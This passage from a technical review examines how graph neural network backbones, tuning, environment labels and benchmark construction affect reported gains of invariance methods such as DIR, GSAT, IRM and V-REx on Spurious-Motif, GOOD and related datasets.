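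DIR also gains 4.04 points over ERM on the balanced data, which removing a spurious correlation can't explain. If the same benefit carries over to the biased datasets, removing the correlation could explain only 1.8 points of DIR's gain at $b=0.5$, 0.4 at $b=0.7$ and 2.2 at $b=0.9$. One possible source of the other 4.04 points is that DIR classifies each graph from a selected quarter of its edges, so the motif can make up a larger share of what the network averages. Two other methods that discard part of the graph, SAG Pool and ASAP, also beat ERM on the balanced data, by 2.2 and 1.5 points, although their results varied by 7 to 8 points between runs.

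Wu and colleagues write that a more expressive rationale generator could help to identify causal features, and suggest two existing architectures, RingGNN and 3WLGNN. But their results show that more structural information does not always help. In their tests, GSN, a network that adds structural features to its messages, matched ERM on the balanced data but scored 34.67% at $b=0.5$, five points below ERM. Structural features describe the base as well as the motif, so they may have made the shortcut easier to use.

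### Random groups instead of environments

Spurious-Motif has no environment labels, so Wu and colleagues gave IRM and V-REx random groups of training graphs, which leave little signal. Suppose that half of the 9,000 training graphs came from a source with $b=0.9$ and half from a source with $b=0.7$. A rule that predicts from the base alone then has error rates of 0.1 and 0.3. With error rates as losses, the variance is 0.01, which V-REx can penalise. If the same graphs are instead split at random into two halves, the error rate is close to 0.2 in both, and chance differences give an average variance of about 0.00002, more than 500 times smaller.

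IRMv1 also loses its signal when the data are split at random. In the three-variable example, the ERM solution's slopes of +0.61 and −0.61 would both become about zero in two random halves of the pooled data, so the penalty would not move the ERM solution. Chen, Zhang and colleagues dismiss such random partitions as mini-batching, the ordinary practice of training on small random batches.

The comparison is fair in one sense, since DIR also had no environment labels and needs none. It does not test whether IRM or V-REx can remove this correlation when given environments in which the correlation differs. Wu and colleagues explain IRM's result on the balanced data with a theoretical argument that IRM has no clear advantage under covariate shift. The random groups are a simpler explanation that applies to all four columns.

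The validation data also matter. Wu and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy had failed to improve for five passes through the data, and they chose the competing methods' settings on the validation data too. The Spurious-Motif validation set has no correlation between base and label, so it favours checkpoints and settings that rely less on the base. A user facing an unknown shift wouldn't have this help, and someone who had 3,000 labelled graphs without the correlation could add them to the training data. Every method had the same help, so it needn't distort the ranking, but it probably raises the accuracies. It doesn't help with graph size, because the validation graphs average only 26.1 nodes.

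### Three ways to update a node

The three networks in this comparison all pass messages between neighbouring nodes, but they combine those messages differently. Let $h_v$ be the vector of node $v$ before a layer and $h_v'$ its vector afterwards. With equal edge weights, the Local Extremum GNN computes

$$h_v'=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_1h_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}\big(W_2h_v-W_3h_u\big)\Big),$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are trained matrices and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The differences let a layer detect whether a node's value is higher or lower than its neighbours' values, which gives the network its name.

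The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours and passes the result through a small feed-forward network (MLP):

$$h_v'=\mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u\Big).$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets how much the node's own vector counts.

Principal neighbourhood aggregation (PNA) summarises the neighbours in several ways at once. In the version that Miao and colleagues used for Spurious-Motif,

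$$h_v'=U\Big(h_v,\ \big[\text{mean},\ \text{min},\ \text{max},\ \text{std},\ \text{sum}\big]_{u\in N(v)}\,M(h_v,h_u)\Big),$$

where $M$ and $U$ are small trained networks and "std" is the standard deviation. The full PNA also rescales these summaries according to the number of neighbours. Miao and colleagues left the rescaling out because they regard it as a kind of attention that could conflict with their own method. They added the sum because PNA had trouble converging without it on their non-molecular datasets.

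These differences matter because the node features are random. Before the motifs are attached to a larger graph, every node in a cycle has two neighbours, while two of the nodes in a house have three. To tell the motifs apart, a network has to infer the number of neighbours from random values. Suppose each node has one feature, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sum over two neighbours then has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.41, and the sum over three has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The two distributions overlap heavily, so one sum is often not enough to determine the count. The maximum also depends on the count (0.67 on average for two neighbours, 0.75 for three), and so does the minimum (0.33 and 0.25). PNA can use all three statistics, whereas each layer of the other two networks has only the sum.

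### GSAT's stochastic attention

Miao and colleagues ran these networks to test their own method, graph stochastic attention (GSAT). Like DIR, it looks for the part of a graph that determines the label. Instead of swapping remainders, it randomly drops edges and makes the model pay to keep an edge reliably present:

1. A GNN computes a vector for every node.
2. For each edge $e$, a small network takes the vectors of its two end nodes and outputs a probability $p_e$ of keeping the edge.
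3. During training, the method draws a random 0 or 1 for each edge with that probability, using a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through the draw.
4. The same GNN processes the graph with the remaining edges and predicts the label.

The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty that pulls every probability towards a fixed value $r$:

$$\beta\sum_{e}\Big[(1-p_e)\ln\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}+p_e\ln\frac{p_e}{r}\Big].$$

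Miao and colleagues set $\beta$ to one divided by the number of edges, so the penalty is an average per edge. For Spurious-Motif, $r$ starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.7. At $r=0.7$, the penalty is zero for an edge with $p_e=0.7$, 0.36 for one that is always present and 1.20 for one that is always absent. If an edge doesn't help the prediction, its probability drifts to 0.7, and random dropping then makes the information it carries unreliable. An edge's probability rises to near 1 only if this lowers the prediction loss by more than the edge's share of the penalty. The edges with probabilities near 1 serve as the explanation.

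GSAT neither compares environments nor fixes the size of the rationale in advance. Miao and colleagues prove that the true subgraph is the best solution of the underlying information-theoretic objective if each label corresponds to exactly one subgraph pattern, apart from independent noise. Spurious-Motif comes close to this condition, with one motif per class. But the proof concerns exact quantities of information and doesn't establish how well a given network can extract them.

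A variant called GSAT* starts from a network already trained with ERM and fine-tunes it with the same loss.

### The gain over ERM on each network

The table combines both papers' results. Each cell lists the values for $b=0.5$, 0.7 and 0.9, in that order. The gains are differences from the ERM row for the same backbone.

| Backbone | Method | Accuracy (%) | Gain over ERM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
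| Local Extremum | ERM | 39.69 / 38.93 / 33.61 | |
| Local Extremum | DIR | 45.50 / 43.36 / 39.87 | +5.81 / +4.43 / +6.26 |
| Local Extremum | GSAT | 53.27 / 56.50 / 53.11 | +13.58 / +17.57 / +19.50 |
| GIN | ERM | 39.87 / 39.04 / 38.57 | |
| GIN | DIR | 45.49 / 41.13 / 37.61 | +5.62 / +2.09 / −0.96 |
| GIN | GSAT | 52.74 / 49.12 / 44.22 | +12.87 / +10.08 / +5.65 |
| PNA | ERM | 68.15 / 66.35 / 61.40 | |
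| PNA | GSAT | 68.74 / 64.38 / 57.01 | +0.59 / −1.97 / −4.39 |

DIR's gain on GIN is almost the same as on the Local Extremum GNN at $b=0.5$, half as large at $b=0.7$, and absent at $b=0.9$, where the difference is −0.96 points. Miao and colleagues averaged ten runs, and the spread they report implies a standard error of about 1.0 for this difference. The result is therefore not good evidence that DIR does harm, but it is good evidence that the original 6.26-point gain did not carry over to GIN.

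GSAT's gain shrinks in the same direction and becomes a loss on PNA. At $b=0.9$, the change is 19.50 points on the Local Extremum GNN, 5.65 on GIN and −4.39 on PNA. The PNA loss is about three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss of 1.97 points at $b=0.7$ could be noise. GSAT* avoids these losses on PNA, with gains of 1.57, 0.96 and 0.09 points, but it is barely distinguishable from ERM there. Miao and colleagues call PNA's performance on Spurious-Motif unexpected.

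Replacing GIN with PNA under ERM adds 28.28, 27.31 and 22.83 points. No method in the table adds as much to either of the other two networks.

Miao and colleagues also measured how well each method's edge scores identify the true motif. They used the probability that an edge in the motif gets a higher score than an edge outside it, so random scores give 50%. DIR on GIN reached about 78% at $b=0.5$ and $b=0.7$ but 49.08% at $b=0.9$, where its gain also disappeared. This fits the earlier concern that DIR's generator may select the base when the bias is strong.

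However, finding the motif and improving label accuracy don't always coincide. At $b=0.9$, GSAT on PNA scored 88.66% on this measure but predicted labels less accurately than PNA alone. IB-subgraph, an older information-bottleneck method listed as GIB in the earlier comparison of guarantees, scored only 47.29% with GIN, but its label accuracy was 7.62 points higher than ERM's. A gain in accuracy on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the motif.

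### What else changed between the two papers

Miao and colleagues found that DIR did slightly worse in their experiments than in the original paper, even after extensive tuning. They write that this is "probably due to the different backbone models used". They were referring to DIR's own accuracy, which was unchanged at $b=0.5$ and 2.2 to 2.3 points lower at the other two levels. That drop accounts for less than a third of DIR's lost gain over ERM at $b=0.9$. The rest comes from ERM's improvement, from 33.61% with the Local Extremum GNN to 38.57% with GIN.

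The backbone is only the probable cause of the difference in ERM's results, because several other things changed with it. Wu and colleagues report using gradient descent rather than stochastic gradient descent, with up to 400 passes through the data and early stopping. Miao and colleagues used batches of 128 graphs, trained GIN for 100 passes, and kept the model from the pass with the best validation accuracy. GIN had two layers of width 64 with dropout, while the Local Extremum GNN had three of width 32. Any of these differences could have changed ERM's accuracy by a few points.

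Tuning is another possible explanation. Miao and colleagues chose the settings for all Spurious-Motif datasets at $b=0.5$ and reused them at 0.7 and 0.9. For DIR, they kept most of the recommended settings but found that the published value of the parameter $\alpha$ didn't work well, so they tried eight values from 10 to 0.000001. DIR's gain held at $b=0.5$, where they tuned it, but faded at 0.7 and 0.9. A setting that suits $b=0.5$ but not $b=0.9$ would produce this pattern, and so would a network on which DIR fails under strong bias.

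For the Local Extremum GNN, Miao and colleagues ran GSAT themselves but took the figures for ERM, V-REx, IRM and DIR from Wu and colleagues' paper. GSAT's gains of 13.58 to 19.50 points on this backbone are therefore differences between two laboratories' training runs. Miao and colleagues must also have trained this backbone with ERM, because GSAT* starts from an ERM-trained network, but their table doesn't include that network's accuracy, which would show how much of GSAT's lead comes from the training procedure.

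The comparison between GIN and PNA is better controlled, since Miao and colleagues ran both with the same data and learning rate. But PNA had four layers of width 80 and trained for 200 passes, twice as many as GIN, so the difference of 23 to 28 points can't be attributed to the update rule alone.

Two gaps limit the conclusions we can draw about invariance methods on these networks. Neither paper ran DIR on PNA, so we don't know whether it would improve the strongest of the three networks. All the IRM and V-REx figures in both papers come from the original experiment with random groups. Closing these gaps would require training ERM and all three invariance methods on each backbone with one procedure, tuning them separately at each bias level, and giving IRM and V-REx environments that really differ.

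### Attention that helps GIN and hurts PNA

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT's components by removing the random dropping, the penalty or both. They ran every version themselves on both GIN and PNA, so these tests give better evidence of a backbone effect than the DIR comparison does. Without random dropping, each edge's message is multiplied by that edge's probability, which is ordinary attention.

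| Version | GIN accuracy (%), b = 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 | PNA accuracy (%), b = 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, no attention | 39.87 / 39.04 / 38.57 | 68.15 / 66.35 / 61.40 |
| Attention only | 43.41 / 45.88 / 42.25 | 56.54 / 48.93 / 45.82 |
| Attention and penalty | 40.34 / 41.90 / 37.98 | 51.92 / 41.22 / 39.56 |
| Attention and random dropping | 45.97 / 49.67 / 49.84 | 59.68 / 58.03 / 53.94 |
| All three (GSAT) | 51.86 / 49.12 / 44.22 | 68.74 / 64.38 / 57.01 |

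The GSAT figure for GIN at $b=0.5$ is 51.86% here and 52.74% in the main results, for what should be the same model.

Attention alone raises GIN's accuracy by 3.5 to 6.8 points and lowers PNA's by 11.6 to 17.4. Adding random dropping without the penalty makes the gain on GIN larger and the loss on PNA smaller. Some versions varied by more than 10 points between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction is the same at all three bias levels.

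The penalty may also affect the two networks differently. At $b=0.9$, adding it to random dropping lowers GIN's accuracy from 49.84% to 44.22% and raises PNA's from 53.94% to 57.01%, though the PNA gain is within the noise. Even so, someone who had tested only GIN at this bias level would have reason to remove the penalty, and doing so would have lowered PNA's accuracy at all three bias levels.

### MNIST-75sp: two tests with one name

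Both papers also report results on MNIST-75sp, which represents each image of a handwritten digit as a graph of at most 75 small patches called superpixels. Random guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy.

| Paper and backbone | ERM | DIR | DIR's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, k-GNN | 12.71% | 20.36% | +7.65 |
| Miao and colleagues, GIN | 95.74% | 88.51% | −7.23 |

No plausible difference between networks explains a gap of 83 points under ERM, so the test sets almost certainly differ. Wu and colleagues add random noise to the node features of the test graphs and list noise as the shift that this dataset measures. Miao and colleagues describe the same dataset, with the standard split and a training set reduced as in Wu and colleagues' paper, but don't mention test noise. For node features, Wu and colleagues use colour intensities and the coordinates of each node's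 centre, while Miao and colleagues mention only the coordinates.

DIR gained 7.65 points on a test where ERM did poorly, but lost 7.23 on one that ERM nearly solved. The test changed along with the backbone, so this reversal isn't evidence about backbones, even though it appears to be the clearest in either paper.

The gain on the noisy version is also hard to interpret by itself. DIR discards a fifth of the edges here as irrelevant. Its shortcut classifier, which uses only those discarded edges, scored 17.09%, which is 4.4 points better than ERM with the complete graph. Much of DIR's lead therefore probably comes from something other than a well-chosen rationale, such as the way the shared encoder was trained.

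### Later results on Spurious-Motif and its relatives

*TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a fourth network on Spurious-Motif, CINpp, which passes messages between edges and rings as well as between nodes. The TopInG method scores edges by importance and treats the graph as if it were built by adding edges from most to least important. It then rewards a clear difference between the connected pieces and rings that form early and those that form late. The paper compared TopInG with GSAT and with GMT-Lin, another method that learns to select subgraphs.

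| Method | GIN accuracy (%), b = 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 | CINpp accuracy (%), b = 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47.45 / 43.57 / 45.39 | 74.70 / 70.41 / 65.90 |
| GMT-Lin | 51.16 / 53.11 / 47.60 | 73.16 / 69.11 / 68.60 |
| TopInG | 52.22 / 54.46 / 50.21 | 79.30 / 75.46 / 77.68 |

The backbone again matters more than the method. Switching from GIN to CINpp adds 16 to 27.5 points, depending on the method and the bias, while switching from GSAT to TopInG adds 4.6 to 11.8 points on either network.

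CINpp also has an advantage specific to this benchmark. Xin and colleagues supply it with every ring of up to five nodes that has no edge cutting across it, a limit they chose by looking at the motifs in their datasets. A house contains a triangle and a square, so CINpp has much of the information it needs to recognise one before training starts. This is legitimate when researchers know that rings matter, as chemists might, but it makes CINpp's accuracy here a poor guide to its accuracy on problems where the relevant pattern is unknown.

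The table has no ERM row for either network, so readers can't compute a gain over ERM. CINpp with plain ERM might score 50% or 75%, and these two scores would lead to opposite conclusions about GSAT. Xin and colleagues' comparison does include DIR on GIN, but the averages and spreads match Miao and colleagues' to the second decimal, so they evidently come from the same experiment and not a replication. Xin and colleagues' GSAT results on GIN are new, and they are about 5 points lower than Miao and colleagues' at $b=0.5$ and $b=0.7$ and 1 point higher at $b=0.9$. The 5-point difference is about as large as DIR's original gain, even though the method, backbone and dataset are nominally unchanged.

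Chen, Zhang and colleagues changed the dataset so that models have to tell houses from cycles, and node colour as well as the base can mislead them. Houses mostly occur with a hexagon and have mostly green nodes, while graphs with cycles have mostly blue nodes. They trained graph convolutional networks, another common type of GNN, with ERM and with IRM. Accuracy under ERM fell sharply as the bias grew, and IRM didn't prevent this. The networks did even worse when graph size also changed. These results agree with the original ones about IRM, but the accuracies aren't comparable because the classes and features differ.

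Halder and colleagues used a related benchmark called Two-piece graphs, where the causal part no longer fully determines the label. Two numbers give the strengths of the invariant and spurious correlations. They compared ERM with GSAT, CIGA and their own method, RIG. RIG first trains an ERM model, then looks for subgraphs shared between the graphs this model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies.

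| Invariant / spurious strength | ERM | GSAT | CIGA | RIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 77.36% | 81.25% | 74.41% | 83.03% |
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 74.64% | 79.12% | 70.67% | 82.05% |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 50.77% | 46.71% | 49.24% | 77.82% |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 42.09% | 36.45% | 38.57% | 65.56% |

GSAT gains about 4 points when the invariant correlation is stronger and loses 4 to 6 points when the spurious correlation is stronger. The original Spurious-Motif can't produce the second case because its motif always determines the label. CIGA does worse than ERM in all four rows, although its results vary by 5 to 12 points between runs. RIG's gain grows from 5.7 points in the first row to 27.1 in the third.

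## Other graph benchmarks

On Spurious-Motif, IRM and V-REx had only random groups of training graphs to compare. The GOOD benchmark records the environment of every training example, so both methods can compare real environments. Six of its 11 datasets contain many separate graphs, and the other five each consist of one large graph whose nodes the model must label.

### How GOOD builds its splits

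For each dataset, Gui and colleagues choose one or two features that shouldn't affect the label, such as the size of a molecule. GOOD-Motif joins the three motifs of Spurious-Motif to five bases (wheel, tree, ladder, star and path), and its chosen features are the base and the size of the graph. GOOD-Motif tests changes in these two features separately, whereas Spurious-Motif changes both at once between training and test.

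In a covariate-shift split, the test data have values of the shifted feature that never occur in training. When GOOD-Motif is split by base, each of the three training environments contains a different base, the validation set contains a fourth, and the test set contains a fifth. The base carries no information about the motif in any of them.

In a concept-shift split, the link between the feature and the label changes. GOOD-CMNIST, a graph version of Colored MNIST, uses ten colours. Each colour usually goes with one digit in the training set, but this link is weak in the validation set and absent in the test set. The share of graphs whose colour matches their digit also differs between training environments. Gui and colleagues can set this share directly in artificial data. They can't alter real molecules, so they scan the dataset and add each molecule to an environment with a probability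 that depends on its feature and its label.

These records give IRM and V-REx the information they need, but the signal can be weak. Gui and colleagues keep the training environments of a concept-shift split similar, because pooling very different match rates would weaken the spurious correlation across the whole training set. If a colour rule had error rates of 5% and 10% in two environments, instead of the 10% and 20% of Colored MNIST, the variance that V-REx penalises would be only a quarter as large. In a covariate-shift split, IRM has nothing to remove, and V-REx has no signal if the network recognises motifs equally well on all three training bases.

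### The leaderboard

GOOD's *Leaderboard*, published after the original paper, gives results from larger searches over each method's settings. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except on GOOD-HIV, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV. The score there is ROC-AUC, the percentage chance of ranking a random inhibitor above a random non-inhibitor, so guessing gives 50.

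| Dataset and feature | Shift | ERM | IRM | V-REx | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | Covariate | 63.80 ± 10.36 | 59.93 ± 11.46 | 66.53 ± 4.04 | 39.99 ± 5.50 |
| Motif, base | Concept | 81.31 ± 0.69 | 80.37 ± 0.80 | 81.34 ± 0.75 | 82.96 ± 4.47 |
| Motif, size | Covariate | 53.46 ± 4.08 | 53.68 ± 4.11 | 54.47 ± 3.42 | 44.83 ± 4.00 |
| Motif, size | Concept | 70.83 ± 0.79 | 70.15 ± 0.64 | 70.58 ± 1.16 | 54.96 ± 9.32 |
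| CMNIST, colour | Covariate | 27.82 ± 3.24 | 29.04 ± 2.10 | 27.65 ± 2.31 | 26.20 ± 4.48 |
| CMNIST, colour | Concept | 42.90 ± 0.67 | 42.73 ± 0.71 | 43.22 ± 0.64 | 28.71 ± 4.66 |
| HIV, scaffold | Covariate | 69.55 ± 2.39 | 70.17 ± 2.78 | 69.34 ± 3.54 | 68.44 ± 2.51 |
| HIV, scaffold | Concept | 72.48 ± 1.26 | 71.78 ± 1.37 | 72.21 ± 1.42 | 71.40 ± 1.48 |
| HIV, size | Covariate | 59.19 ± 2.29 | 59.94 ± 1.59 | 58.49 ± 2.28 | 57.67 ± 3.75 |
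| HIV, size | Concept | 61.91 ± 2.29 | under-fitted | 61.21 ± 2.00 | 74.39 ± 1.45 |
| SST2, length | Covariate | 80.52 ± 1.13 | 80.75 ± 1.17 | 80.20 ± 1.39 | 81.55 ± 1.06 |
| SST2, length | Concept | 72.92 ± 1.10 | 77.45 ± 2.37 | 72.92 ± 0.95 | 67.98 ± 3.07 |

V-REx is within about 1.1 standard errors of ERM in all twelve of these rows. Its 2.7-point lead on the first row is small compared with the 10 points by which ERM's runs vary there. IRM has one clear gain, of 4.5 points on SST2 under concept shift. The task there is to judge a sentence's sentiment from its grammar tree, and the misleading feature is sentence length.

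DIR's results vary far more. Under covariate shift in the base, its accuracy is 24 points below ERM's and not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Gui and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to DIR's swaps using only parts of the training graphs, as described earlier. The drop may be so large because the rationale generator selects edges from the unfamiliar base and leaves out the motif. Under concept shift in the base, DIR has the highest mean accuracy of the four methods, but its lead of 1.65 points over ERM is only about 1.2 standard errors.

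The gain of 12.5 points on GOOD-HIV is much too large to be noise. On molecules like those in training, the original paper reports 79.19 for DIR and 88.05 for ERM, as we would expect if DIR stopped using a helpful shortcut. Both versions of CIGA gain about 11 points on the same split as DIR's gain, whereas GSAT loses 5, so selecting a subgraph doesn't produce the gain by itself. The choice of checkpoint also matters. In the original paper, ERM scored 63.26 when the checkpoint was chosen on a shifted validation set and 44.75 when it was chosen on an unshifted one.

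### What the larger search changed

The next table gives the original score first and the leaderboard score second.

| Dataset, feature and shift | ERM | IRM | V-REx | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base, covariate | 68.66 → 63.80 | 70.65 → 59.93 | 71.47 → 66.53 | 61.50 → 39.99 |
| Motif, base, concept | 81.44 → 81.31 | 80.71 → 80.37 | 81.56 → 81.34 | 72.14 → 82.96 |
| HIV, scaffold, covariate | 69.58 → 69.55 | 67.97 → 70.17 | 70.77 → 69.34 | 67.47 → 68.44 |
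| HIV, size, concept | 63.26 → 61.91 | 59.90 → none | 60.23 → 61.21 | 72.61 → 74.39 |
| SST2, length, covariate | 81.30 → 80.52 | 79.91 → 80.75 | 80.64 → 80.20 | 77.65 → 81.55 |
| SST2, length, concept | 72.43 → 72.92 | 77.47 → 77.45 | 73.16 → 72.92 | 68.76 → 67.98 |

Between the original tables and the leaderboard, DIR moves from last to first among the four methods on two splits, GOOD-Motif under concept shift in the base and SST2 under covariate shift. IRM falls below ERM on GOOD-Motif under covariate shift but rises above it on GOOD-HIV's scaffold split, where V-REx loses first place. The two gains that stand out in the leaderboard, DIR's on GOOD-HIV and IRM's on SST2, were about the same size in the original tables.

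Gui and colleagues originally singled out V-REx as one of the stronger methods. In their comparison, it had the best or joint-best score on six of the 20 splits that involve whole graphs. On the leaderboard, it leads or ties for the lead on none of these splits, or on two if one leaves out GSAT and CIGA, which the original comparison didn't include.

A larger search didn't always improve results. DIR lost 21.5 points on GOOD-Motif under covariate shift in the base. On GOOD-ZINC, where the task is to predict a molecule's solubility, IRM's error under covariate shift in size rose from 0.24 to 0.70, while ERM's stayed near 0.23 or 0.24. GOOD gives no reason for either change. A larger search may be more likely to find a setting that suits the validation environment but fails in the test environment.

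### Graph transformers

GOOD uses one type of backbone for each dataset, so its results can't show whether a gain would hold with a different type. In *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, Niv and Rabin (2025) trained three backbones with seven methods, including ERM, IRM and V-REx but not DIR. They used four of GOOD's covariate-shift splits and no concept-shift split.

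Their message-passing network, vGIN, is a GIN with an extra "virtual" node that exchanges messages with all the others. MHA is a pure graph transformer, in which every node draws directly on every other node and the network computes how much weight each pair gets. The hybrid, GPS, does both in each layer and adds the results:

$$X'=\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{GIN}(X,A)+\mathrm{MHA}(X)\big),$$

where $X$ holds the node vectors and $A$ records which nodes have an edge between them. The three backbones have roughly equal numbers of parameters. Niv and Rabin tuned one or two settings for each method and chose checkpoints on data resembling the training set. The OOD accuracies are averages of four runs, without spreads:

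| Backbone | Method | CMNIST, colour | Motif, size | Motif, base | SST2, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vGIN | ERM | 28.74% | 37.23% | 47.20% | 69.57% |
| vGIN | IRM | 28.13% | 35.93% | 40.97% | 76.76% |
| vGIN | V-REx | 26.04% | 37.01% | 35.10% | 64.96% |
| MHA | ERM | 23.43% | 88.34% | 92.48% | 78.23% |
| MHA | IRM | 26.61% | 85.82% | 92.34% | 77.89% |
| MHA | V-REx | 28.76% | 87.09% | 64.95% | 75.48% |
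| GPS | ERM | 87.03% | 84.24% | 92.17% | 80.86% |
| GPS | IRM | 89.26% | 82.93% | 92.24% | 80.03% |
| GPS | V-REx | 87.72% | 65.14% | 67.97% | 78.75% |

Averaged over the four splits, ERM scores 45.7% with vGIN, 70.6% with MHA and 86.1% with GPS. IRM's average differs from ERM's by at most 0.3 points on every backbone. On SST2, IRM beats ERM by 7.2 points with vGIN, its only large gain with that backbone, but trails ERM by 0.3 points with MHA and 0.8 with GPS.

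Other methods show the same pattern. Coral, which matches the covariance of the features across environments, gains 17.0 points on vGIN under the size shift but loses 3.9 on MHA and 5.9 on GPS. DANN trains the features so that a second classifier can't tell the environments apart. Under the base shift, it gains 11.5 points on vGIN and 0.1 on MHA, but loses 1.9 on GPS. Part of the reason is that ERM with either transformer leaves little to gain under the base shift, since its OOD accuracy is within 1.4 points of its in-distribution accuracy.

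V-REx does worse than ERM on average with all three backbones, by 4.9, 6.6 and 11.2 points. Poor tuning may explain this. On the base split, V-REx also lowers accuracy on graphs like those in training, from 93.6% to 77.9% with MHA. The base is not a useful shortcut in that split, so the penalty evidently interfered with learning the motifs.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of transformers. Gui and colleagues used a similar rule for choosing checkpoints, and their ERM networks scored 69.97% on GOOD-Motif's base split, 51.28% on its size split and 77.76% on SST2, which is 8 to 23 points above Niv and Rabin's vGIN. The transformers still clearly beat these scores on both GOOD-Motif splits, but by only 0.5 to 3.1 points on SST2.

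Besides attention, the backbones differ in depth and input. GPS has seven or ten layers, while vGIN has three or four. The transformers also receive random-walk encodings, which describe each node by how likely a random walk is to return to it after a given number of steps. A three-step return is possible only in a triangle, so the encoding helps reveal a house directly. Niv and Rabin describe no such input for vGIN. They attribute the results largely to attention across the whole graph, but on GOOD-CMNIST the pure transformer does worse than vGIN when both are trained with ERM. Only the combination of attention and message passing reaches 87%, and the reason remains unclear.

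### Labels for single nodes

In the remaining GOOD datasets, the task is to label the nodes of one large graph, for example by predicting the subject of each paper in a citation network. IRM and V-REx score almost the same as ERM on these datasets. In Gui and colleagues' original tables, V-REx is within 0.1 points of ERM on 12 of the 14 node-level splits.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with two backbones in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*. A graph convolutional network (GCN) combines neighbours with fixed weights, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows OOD accuracy averaged over six splits for each kind of shift. CIA and CIA-LRA are the paper's own methods.

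| Backbone | Shift | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CIA | CIA-LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Covariate | 57.74% | 57.59% | 58.46% | 59.68% | 61.94% |
| GAT | Concept | 59.57% | 59.46% | 59.83% | 60.89% | 63.03% |
| GCN | Covariate | 57.52% | 57.12% | 57.62% | 58.38% | 59.79% |
| GCN | Concept | 60.75% | 60.84% | 60.98% | 61.83% | 65.31% |

IRM's gains range from −0.40 to +0.09 points, and V-REx's range from +0.10 to +0.72. The 0.72-point gain comes mostly from WebKB, a dataset of university web pages on which V-REx's accuracy varied by 8 points between runs.

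Wang and colleagues trace the problem to message passing. In their model, a node's label depends on an invariant feature $X_1$ after $k$ rounds of averaging over neighbours, and a spurious feature $X_2$ depends on the label and the environment:

$$Y=\tilde A^{k}X_1+n_1,\qquad X_2=\tilde A^{m}Y+n_2+\epsilon^e.$$

Here $\tilde A$ performs one round of averaging, $m$ is the number of rounds used to generate the spurious feature, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are noise, and $\epsilon^e$ changes with the environment. Without a graph, the model reduces to $Y=X_1+n_1$ and $X_2=Y+n_2+\epsilon^e$, and Wang and colleagues prove that both IRMv1 and V-REx can then learn to use $X_1$ alone.

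With a graph, the network also has to find the right number of rounds. If it averages $s$ times and ignores $X_2$, the IRMv1 penalty is zero only when the weight $\theta_1$ on its feature satisfies

$$\theta_1=\frac{(\tilde A^{k}X_1)^\top(\tilde A^{s}X_1)}{(\tilde A^{s}X_1)^\top(\tilde A^{s}X_1)}$$

in every environment, or when $\theta_1$ is zero. For $s=k$ the fraction is always 1. Otherwise it generally depends on how the nodes are connected, and so on the environment. Suppose each round shrinks $X_1$ to 0.5 of its size in one environment and to 0.8 in another, and the true number of rounds is two. The label is then $0.25X_1$ in the first environment and $0.64X_1$ in the second, apart from noise. A network that averages once has $0.5X_1$ and $0.8X_1$ to work with, so it needs a weight of 0.5 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. IRMv1 penalises any single weight, even though the network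 uses only the causal feature.

A GCN with a fixed number of layers can't correct this if the number is wrong. A GAT can adjust the distance over which it aggregates, but Wang and colleagues prove that neither objective forces it to learn the right distance, and that some solutions of both objectives use $X_2$. They don't show that training finds these solutions. Results so close to ERM's could also have other causes. On WebKB, V-REx and ERM have identical OOD scores under both shifts in Gui and colleagues' tables, possibly because the tuned penalty was too weak to matter.

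CIA pulls together the features of nodes that have the same label but come from different environments. This resembles the reversed condition described earlier for IRM, which requires the average feature given the label to be the same in every environment. It suits Wang and colleagues' model because $\epsilon^e$ shifts $X_2$ even among nodes with the same label. CIA gains 0.9 to 1.9 points over ERM, but it can pull features together too strongly. With a large penalty weight on a synthetic four-class problem, its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing, after about 50 passes through the data. CIA-LRA pulls together only the features of nearby nodes and needs no environment labels. It gains 2.3 to 4.6 points, but it adds a second network that selects edges, so its gain doesn't come from the objective alone.

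### Learning only some of the invariant features

A model can avoid spurious features and still miss some of the invariant ones. For example, a molecule may inhibit HIV through any of several chemical groups. If one group is enough to predict the training labels, neither IRM nor V-REx requires the model to learn the others, and the model fails on a test molecule that has only those.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity*, tested this on a variant of Spurious-Motif with three invariant subgraphs attached to each base. They took the test graphs that a model classified correctly, removed two of the three subgraphs at random and measured how much the predicted probability changed. Their summary measure is in effect the average size of the change. At two levels of bias, it was 0.32 and 0.36 for IRMv1, 0.31 and 0.32 for V-REx, and 0.25 and 0.26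 for GREA, which creates environments as DIR does. It was 0.15 and 0.16 for their own method, LIRS, which first learns the spurious features and then removes them from the features that ERM has learned, so that more of the invariant ones remain.

The test has two weaknesses. The comparison omits ERM, so the incomplete learning may not come from the invariance penalties. A network that had learned all three subgraphs and added up their evidence would also become less confident after losing two of them. The results fit the hypothesis that IRM and V-REx learn only part of what is invariant, but they don't establish how much the penalties contribute.

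### When the output should change

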